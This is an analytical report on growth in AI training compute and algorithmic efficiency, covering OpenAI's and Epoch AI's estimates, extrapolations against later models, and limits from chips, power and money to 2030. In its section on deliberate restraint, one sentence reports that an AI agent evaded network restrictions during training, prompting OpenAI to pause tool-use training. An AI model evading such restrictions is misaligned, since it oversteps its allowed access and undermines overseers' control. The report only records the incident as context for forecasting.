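| Epoch AI | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 months | about 77,000x |

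The growth rate for language models is as high as OpenAI's, but much of it is probably catch-up. Language models started with far less training compute than the largest game-playing systems and reached the frontier around 2020. After that, compute for the ten largest language models grew about 5x a year.

### How the window and the outliers change the rate

The choice of years is enough to explain why OpenAI's growth rate differs from the 2022 estimate. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models, about twice as many as OpenAI had used. The 62 later models gave 4.5 months. A single line fitted to all 93 models gave 5.7 months, longer than for either group alone. This can happen because the line for the earlier models ends at 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the later ones starts about 20 times lower. A few very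 large systems at the end of 2017 probably pulled the earlier line up.

AlphaGo Zero and a sister system, AlphaGo Master, have a particularly strong effect on the fitted growth rate. In 2018 they were at the end of the record and made growth look faster, but in later datasets they are near the start of the recent period and make growth since then look slower. For record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of about a year with the two systems and roughly seven to nine months without them. They advise against fitting lines to record-setters at all, because outliers dominate such a series.

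Epoch AI left the two systems out of its preferred estimate for the period after 2018, arguing that they are atypical of modern AI because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Excluding them was reasonable when the aim was to forecast language models. But developers now also train language models on model-generated data, so the exclusion is harder to defend as a general rule.

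The evidence for the slowdown is stronger than the evidence for its date or size. A line with a bend outperformed a straight line in every resampled version of Epoch AI's frontier data, but the 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from October 2016 to August 2019. As one explanation, Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning projects were small compared with the hardware already available. Developers could therefore increase training compute quickly by using more of that hardware, until runs above about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

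### The 2018 rate tested against Grok 4

OpenAI estimates that AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, in October 2017. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 93 months later. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled a little over 27 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 170 million, and the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the extrapolation was roughly 50,000 times too high. By these estimates, compute grew about 2.8x a year between the two models.

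Part of this error comes from starting the extrapolation at AlphaGo Zero. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) paper with the same title as OpenAI's, instead extended the fitted line. That line reached about one million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021. Continued to July 2025, it is about 1,000 times too high. The remaining factor of 50 is about how far AlphaGo Zero was above the line. A random-walk forecast would have carried that excess forward in full because it starts from the latest data point.

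The other published rates can be tested in the same way.

| Rate | Starting point | Extrapolation to July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP | 50,000 times too high |
| OpenAI, 3.4 months | Lohn and Musser's line, end of 2021 | about 5 × 10^29 | 1,000 times too high |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 9.9 months | Record-setters' trend, February 2022 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 28 times too low |
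| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 5.7 months | Record-setters' trend, February 2022 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 times too low |
| Epoch AI, 4x to 5x a year | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4.5 to 6.4 × 10^26 | about right |

Most of these are calculations from the published rates, not forecasts by the analysts. OpenAI claimed only that nobody should be confident of a slowdown in the short term. But its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a US House committee in 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing types of hardware. That would have multiplied training compute by about 205,000. By March 2023 the largest model was GPT-4, with about 130 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

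Relying on a short record could also produce forecasts that are too low. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that compute was doubling more slowly than once every two years between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A projection from GPT-3 at that rate would have been at least 280 times too low by July 2025.

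The error formula for a random walk would have given reason not to rely on OpenAI's trend for so long. For a forecast 7.75 years ahead based on five yearly changes, a 50,000-fold error falls inside the 95% range only if the volatility is about 0.9 or higher. Volatility that high is plausible for a series driven by a few exceptional projects, and it would have made the forecast almost useless.

Epoch AI's rate was the most accurate, but it was extrapolated over the shortest period. The analysis also checks the rate against GPT-4. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, consistent with the estimate of 2 × 10^25, but the data used to fit the rate already included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates give 0.8 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, a range that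 is still useful but spans nearly a factor of nine.

### Faster compute growth as a reason for pessimism

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's 2018 figures were evidence that very capable AI would come later, though many people had taken them as evidence that it would come sooner. People already knew how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each increase in compute must have produced less progress than they had assumed. Growth that fast was also less sustainable.

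Suppose AI gained ten units of ability in five years and compute was the only cause. If compute doubled every 18 months, there were 3.3 doublings, each worth three units. If it doubled every 3.4 months, there were 17.6 doublings, each worth 0.57 units. Both doubling times give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate. But if compute had been doubling every 3.4 months and slows to doubling every 18 months, the next five years bring 1.9 units instead of ten.

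Garfinkel considered this something like the default reading. In other fields, people usually treat rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for instance, worry that their spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed level. Garfinkel thought anyone who treats AI differently should give clear reasons.

To give such a reason, Garfinkel wrote, a forecaster could estimate from the human brain how much compute human-level AI needs, show that developers will have that much before growth hits its limits, and argue that little else is missing. Faster growth in compute would then bring human-level AI closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. He found it very hard to make all three steps convincing. He added that OpenAI's data cover only the best-funded projects and may imply little if progress depends on the compute that typical researchers have.

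He was right that the growth rate would fall. He also expected progress to slow and disappoint, but Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since 2024. This doesn't refute his argument about returns, which assumed that compute was a main driver of progress and that nothing else changed much. Reasoning training and other improvements to methods let developers get more from each unit of compute. His argument is still a useful check on anyone who cites fast compute growth as good news without asking how much progress it produced.

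### When the trend would become unaffordable

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long OpenAI's compute trend could remain affordable. Compute use was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of compute fell tenfold every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. Costs would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain the trend for five to six years if it spent 1% of GDP, and radically cheaper hardware might extend it to about ten years.

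Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise with later data and a price of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. On their trend line, the largest model would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027, because demand for compute would double about seven times in that time. By the end of 2025, training a single model would also take every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

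Both papers were right that the trend could not last, but it ended long before training became unaffordable. GPT-3 was below the trend line in 2020, and Lohn and Musser thought it probably cost about $4.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that even Grok 4 cost around $500 million, a fortieth of Carey's ceiling for a private company. Carey presented his dates as upper limits, so an earlier end doesn't contradict him.

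Lohn and Musser went further and argued that progress would have to rely less on compute. They called data traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips. Grok 4 later used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3. According to CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later CSET paper found that compute for the largest models was still growing in the early 2020s, but more slowly than in the 2010s. Showing that developers can't afford growth of 11.5x a year rules out that rate, but it gives no reason to prefer 1.5x to 4.5x.

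### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

Before GPT-5, each main version of OpenAI's GPT series used about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

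Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to the returns on post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning models then introduced methods based on reinforcement learning (training a model on the outcomes of its own attempts), which made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs about as well as one that uses the newer methods with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

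OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more training data of the right kind and more time, and rivals were putting pressure on OpenAI to release something soon. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore took a smaller model and scaled post-training as far as it could.

In Epoch AI's example, the compute bill for the final training run falls by 89%, from $202 million to $22 million, with no loss of ability. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Eight months of that growth would raise the newer model's total to $220 million, above the original $202 million. A forecaster who fitted a trend across the drop would find a steep decline in training compute, while one who started from the low point would find growth of about 32x a year. Neither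 rate could last, because post-training can grow this fast only while it is a small part of the total.

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier trend and said GPT-6 would probably be trained with more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a year later, but testing the prediction requires a reliable estimate of the compute used to train that model.

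The shift also makes it harder to decide what to count as training compute. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include the compute used to train the large one. Compute that a model uses after release to reason through an answer does not count, even though it can improve the answer.

Measuring a developer's total compute avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly 4x a year. That is close to the old training trend, even though GPT-5 fell below it. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and Epoch AI infers from media reports that most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments. Total capacity is therefore a poor guide to the size of any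 single training run.

### The rate in late 2026

Epoch AI's most recent estimate, from late 2026, is that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. The estimate is based on the five largest models. Training costs have grown 3.5x a year, which implies that a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much training compute each year as the year before.

The choice of models matters even more here than it did in 2018. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most about 1.6x a year. Growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. Both rates can be correct because the largest models were often not the best ones. Forecasters should use the 5x rate to predict hardware needs, but to predict capability from compute they have to explain why the best models needed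 so little more.

Most of the recent figures are outside estimates. In 2018 OpenAI could check most of its numbers with the researchers involved, but Epoch AI found that the developers of several models above 10^25 FLOP had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. Epoch AI searched for models above this threshold partly by looking for ones that scored as well as models known to exceed it. This is a sensible way to find missing models, but it makes any later comparison of compute with test scores partly circular.

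As with OpenAI's base, errors in the estimates have a limited effect on the growth rate. If the latest figures were all double the true values, the annual factor since 2020 would fall only from about 5 to 4.4. Missing models are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's counts include only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, and in mid-2026 its largest known run was still Grok 4, a year after that model's release. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from Gemini Ultra would by then have produced a run of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, four to six times as large as Grok 4's. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed, or at least one developer has trained a larger model without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its compute.

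## Training compute in 2030: chips, power, money and building time

A record of fast growth does not show that anyone could build the machines a projection implies. To check this, forecasters work out which inputs the projected training run would need and compare them with what suppliers could deliver by the target date. The basic relation is

training compute = electrical power × operations per unit of energy × length of the run

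Epoch AI reports that the power drawn by the largest training runs has grown 2.2x a year, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips 1.4x, and the length of runs between 1.26x and 1.5x. Multiplied together, these factors imply that training compute has grown 3.9x to 4.6x a year, which is close to the measured trend. Each input has its own limits, so a forecaster can ask which will reach its limits first.

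### The 2024 feasibility study

Epoch AI's August 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year, which would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030.

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 takes about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The projected run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, developers to switch to less precise arithmetic that takes half the energy, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW), compared with about 1 GW for the largest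 aluminium smelters.

US data centres had about 40 GW of power capacity, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of it into one training run, the run would have 8 GW. A single campus would probably offer 5 GW at most, so the company might have to spread the run over several sites. That looked feasible, because the sites need to exchange results only once per batch of training data.

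The same run would need chips with the combined computing power of almost 20 million H100s. High-bandwidth memory and the capacity to package chips with it limited production more than silicon did, because AI chips used only a small part of the most advanced production lines. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year under these constraints.

The web does not hold enough text for the projected training run. It has about 500 trillion tokens (word fragments), some 30 times the largest known training set. Developers usually increase model size and training data in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the data. All of that text would support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of what the projection requires. The rest of the data would have to come from images, video or the output of AI models.

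The last constraint is latency, the delay while chips compute and exchange results. Training has to process batches of data one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time, so a run of a given length can fit only a limited number.

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run it would allow, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
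| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | set by batch size and network delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power likely to run short first and chips second. The ranges for power, chips and data all start below that figure, and a run needs all three, so the chance of having enough of all of them is lower than the chance of having enough of any one. But the power estimates rely on what utilities and analysts expected, and companies willing to pay for new power stations might get more.

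The margins are also small when measured in years of growth. The central estimate for chips is 100 million H100 equivalents, five times what the run needs. If supply then stopped growing, compute growth of 4x a year would use up that margin in 14 months. The study therefore supports the trend to about 2030 but gives little reason to extend it much further.

Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute, 4x a year, with the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (2x a year from 1980 to 1987), solar installation (1.5x from 2001 to 2010) and human genome sequencing (3.3x from 2008 to 2015). It grew faster than all of them, and for longer. But the figures for phones and solar panels cover whole industries, while the training trend follows the largest single projects, which can grow by taking a bigger share of their industry. The world's total AI computing capacity is a fairer comparison, and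 it has grown between 2x and 3x a year, which is fast but not unprecedented.

### The 2025 projection and its conditions

A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected a slightly smaller run of 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of the time. The cluster would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP, and draw about 10 GW. That is more than three times the power per unit of compute projected in the 2024 study. One likely reason is that the earlier calculation allowed for runs to become three times as long, while Epoch AI later thought their length might level off.

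The cost looks less extreme beside the revenue that might pay for it. Leading developers' revenue had been growing about 3x a year, and at that rate it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Spending plans were already consistent with the compute trend until 2028. Epoch AI named three developments that could take growth off the trend:

- Investors could lose confidence, or governments could regulate AI tightly.
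- The supply of chips or energy could fall short.
- The way developers produce AI could change, for example if AI automated much of the research. This could also speed up progress.

Revenue has so far exceeded what the projection required. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. That pace almost certainly can't last, but it weakens the case that a lack of customers will cause a slowdown before 2028.

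### One run's share of the world's chips

In a footnote, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it was under way. The installed stock was growing 2.3x a year and training compute 4x to 5x, so the largest runs had to take a growing share. If runs stay the same length, the share after t years is

2.5% × (4.5 ÷ 2.3)^t

The share of the world's AI chips needed for a single training run roughly doubles each year. At that rate, it would grow from 2.5% in September 2025 to 100% by early 2031, after about 5.5 years (log 40 ÷ log 1.96).

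No developer could get that many. In the 2024 study's power estimate, one run could use at most about 26% of AI capacity (80% of a third of the total). Under that limit, the trend can continue for only 3.5 years, until early 2029. So the two studies' assumptions are consistent only if runs get longer or the stock grows faster than 2.3x a year.

The stock has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that it roughly tripled in 2025. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's list of recent findings, reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year.

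| Growth of the world's stock | One run needs 26% of it | One run needs all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3x a year | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| 2.6x a year | around the end of 2029 | mid-2032 |
| 3x a year | mid-2031 | late 2034 |

The limit depends on the ratio between the growth rates of training compute and the chip stock, so a modest change in how fast the stock grows moves the limit by years. Anyone who expects the training trend to continue past 2030 is therefore also making an assumption about chip production.

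The argument applies to companies as well as single runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. To sustain 4x a year after that, the industry would need to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically. People who expect the compute trend to hold through the 2030s usually believe AI will have this effect.

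### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs have supplied part of the past growth in compute, and the limit of about nine months on their length comes from a simple trade-off. Suppose a model must be finished on a fixed date. If the developer starts L years before that date, it gets L years of computation, but with chips and algorithms that are L years old. If these improve by a factor of G each year, the value of the run is proportional to

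L × G^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln G. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, so G is 4.05 and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches its published estimate (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If run length grows 1.4x a year, developers would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

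Training runs may have stopped getting longer well before this limit. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI mentioned accounts of frontier runs settling at around two months. It expected run length to grow only 10% to 20% a year to 2030, because developers want to release new models often. Developers would then need more chips and power to keep compute on trend. In the same report, Epoch AI expected power for the largest runs to grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year and reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

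A training run's share of the world's chips has to rise 1.4x a year while runs lengthen 1.4x a year, and 1.96x a year once they stop lengthening. If the lengthening had continued until May 2027, a run would need the whole stock of chips in early 2032 instead of early 2031, assuming the stock grows 2.3x a year. So the limit on run length brings the limit on chips closer, and a forecaster who treats the two as separate risks will underestimate how abruptly growth could slow.

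### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario made its share assumption explicit. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power, split the growth of the leading company's compute into three factors:

- Chips would become 1.35x more efficient each year.
- Factories would produce 1.65x more of them each year. Together with the first factor, this would make the world's stock grow about 2.25x.
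- The leading company's share of the stock would grow 1.5x a year.

Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of about 3.4x a year. Only the first two could continue indefinitely. The third is growth in the company's share, which rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to around 20% at the end of 2027 and at that pace would pass 100% by the end of 2031.

Some of the forecast can already be compared with later estimates. Those in the table come from Epoch AI's work on company compute and its list of known training runs.

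| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | about 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million operating |
| Leading company's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 10% to 15% (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | about $16 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
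| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) |

The forecasts of chips and money were close or too low. The forecast of the world's stock of chips was partly lucky, since Dean started from 8.5 million chips at the end of 2024, while a stock that tripled to 20 million would have started below 7 million. By contrast, the projected training run was eight times as large as any that outsiders have identified.

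A shortage of chips doesn't explain that gap. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Dean assumed that a leading company would use 40% of its compute for training runs and that chips would achieve 40% of their peak speed. On those assumptions, OpenAI's chips could have performed about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in six months. Unless an undisclosed model of that size exists, developers have preferred to use their chips for serving users, experiments and smaller runs. Dean called his split of compute between uses a best guess, and it is the least supported part of the forecast.

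The chips for the 2030 run also look easier to obtain than they did in 2024. If the run used 40% of its developer's chips, the developer would need about 50 million H100 equivalents, or 29 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI would reach that total in mid-2028 if its stock of chips grew 4x a year, and in early 2030 even if it grew only 2.3x a year. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, training compute would have to grow 3.6x a year from late 2026 to reach 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, or 4.3x a year to reach 2 × 10^29, and neither rate is faster than the past trend.

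### Longer building times

A trend can also slow without reaching any fixed limit, because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI argued, based on spending up to mid-2025, that investors would not pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sold, and then decide on the next. Each round would take longer than the last, because the time from planning to deployment rises with the size of the investment.

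| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

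OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times on average, so Epoch AI expected the cluster around 2035.

The delay reaches five years because the extra waiting time accumulates over successive investments. For example, suppose investors pay for growth of 2.2x at a time and wait for the results before paying for more. Each step takes about four months (0.34 years) longer than the one before, so the extra time over five steps is 0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) years, or about five years. Counting an extra year only once for each tenfold increase would give less than two years, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two such increases. Most of the five-year delay disappears if investors fund the next project before seeing the results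 of the last. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that lead times grow by only four months per tenfold increase, which would cut the delay in this example to under two years.

Investors have not waited so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x a year at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Both rates are well above the 2.2x rate that, according to the argument, would decline.

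This does not refute the argument, because the two companies have partly avoided building times by taking over existing capacity. Anthropic, for instance, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that xAI had built for its own use. Such deals add nothing to the world's supply of compute and are possible only while other companies have chips to give up, so lead times should matter more once the leading developers hold most of the chips. Epoch AI also said that its argument concerns a company's total compute, and that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two by using a larger share of that total.

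Construction data are mixed on whether growth is slowing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its list of planned sites implies slower growth, from 1.1 million H100 equivalents at xAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, a doubling time of about ten months. Companies may still announce or enlarge other sites for 2028. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5x a year, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025. Worldwide, additions of AI computing capacity have grown 2.5x a year since 2024, and Epoch AI found that signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant.

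*Slowdown After 2028* makes the stronger prediction that after 2027–2029, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly than it does now, just as developers run out of natural text. If each increase takes three to four times as long, growth of 4.5x a year falls to about 1.5x. Chip performance per dollar improves at close to that rate, so compute would grow roughly that fast even if training budgets stopped growing. The roughly six years of scaling after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years to repeat. This prediction can't be tested against spending data to late 2026, because it concerns growth after spending reaches its ceiling.

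### Deliberate restraint

None of these calculations covers a developer that has the chips, power and money for a training run but decides not to start it. OpenAI held back training twice in 2026. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some reinforcement-learning training for safety reasons and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent evaded network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training with tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

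Short pauses have little effect on a forecast for 2030. If growth resumes at 4.5x a year, a two-week pause leaves training compute at any later date about 6% lower than without the pause, and a six-month pause leaves it about 53% lower. These figures may overstate the loss, because chip deliveries continue during a pause and the developer can start with a larger cluster afterwards. A lasting limit would matter far more. If an agreement held growth to 2x a year for four years, training compute would rise 16-fold instead of about 410-fold.

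New models appeared soon after the September pause. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 17 November 2026. Development therefore continued, but the pause may still have delayed some of the largest training runs.

The record of training compute since 2010 contains no long, industry-wide halt, so a forecast that estimates volatility from that record gives such a halt almost no probability. Forecasters have to use judgement to add this risk. A 5% chance each year of a twelve-month halt implies about a 19% chance of at least one in four years. Including this risk would barely change the median forecast for 2030, but it could lower the bottom of a 90% range by a factor of up to 4.5.

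## Algorithmic efficiency: measuring it and projecting it

Chips, power and money limit how many operations a developer can perform, but better methods get more out of each operation. The yearly *efficiency gain* is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Published estimates range from about 1.6x to about 60x. Over five years, the lowest would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 10 and the highest by nearly 800 million. Much of the spread is because the estimates measure different things.

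### Catching up and advancing the frontier

*Catch-up* progress reduces the compute needed to reach a result that someone has already achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI risk institute MIRI, compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a reduction of about 40x per year.

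Progress at the *frontier* produces results that nobody had achieved before. Suppose a developer trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later uses the same compute and better methods to train a more capable one. If the old methods would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to match the new model, the frontier gain is 6x. But nobody trained a model that large with the old methods, so analysts have to use results from smaller models to estimate how it would have performed.

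Developers who are catching up know that the result is possible, and they can train on the output of a model that already achieves it. This technique, *distillation*, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation can't take the best models beyond what they can already do. The catch-up rate therefore indicates how soon smaller companies can afford a known ability, but forecasting the best models requires the frontier rate.

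### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later models needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, on a standard set of photographs called ImageNet. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44. They describe this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. They thought this might be an underestimate, partly because they ignored savings from less precise arithmetic and better use of chips, and partly because researchers had tuned AlexNet for the accuracy it reached but later models for higher accuracy.

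The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. The faster rate, about 250,000x a year, is a poor basis for a projection because it comes from the few recent models that reached 88%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes the paper's main estimate as a halving time of nine months, or 2.5x a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.4x to 8x.

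### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 by their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. They fitted this formula:

L = E + A/(N × q_N)^α + B/(D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that no model could remove. The factors q_N and q_D represent how well current methods use parameters and data, and the fit assumes that both grow exponentially. On this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year (95% interval 1.8x to 6.3x), which most later authors round to 3x. The transformer contributed about 7x, or nearly two years of progress at that rate.

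The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that methods differ and that developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods use less data, the fit underestimates how useful data is and wrongly attributes some of its effect to the passage of time.

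The fit may underestimate β. It gives about 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37. Because the estimated rate of progress is divided by β, it could be about nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. Correcting for this would lower an estimate of 2.7x a year to 1.1x. Whitfill calls this analysis a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the size of the models in their data. The fit could instead underestimate progress if the developers with the best methods also have the most data.

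### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so no single test can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a fairly easy benchmark. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on the benchmarks used for each.

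To separate methods from compute, the researchers then assumed

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Without better methods, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, as much compute to get the same improvement.

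The estimate of k is based on only twelve models. The original LLaMA generation gives a gain of 5x a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4x and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x. When k is low, compute explains less of the improvement, so the calculation attributes more of it to methods. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

### The 60x estimate

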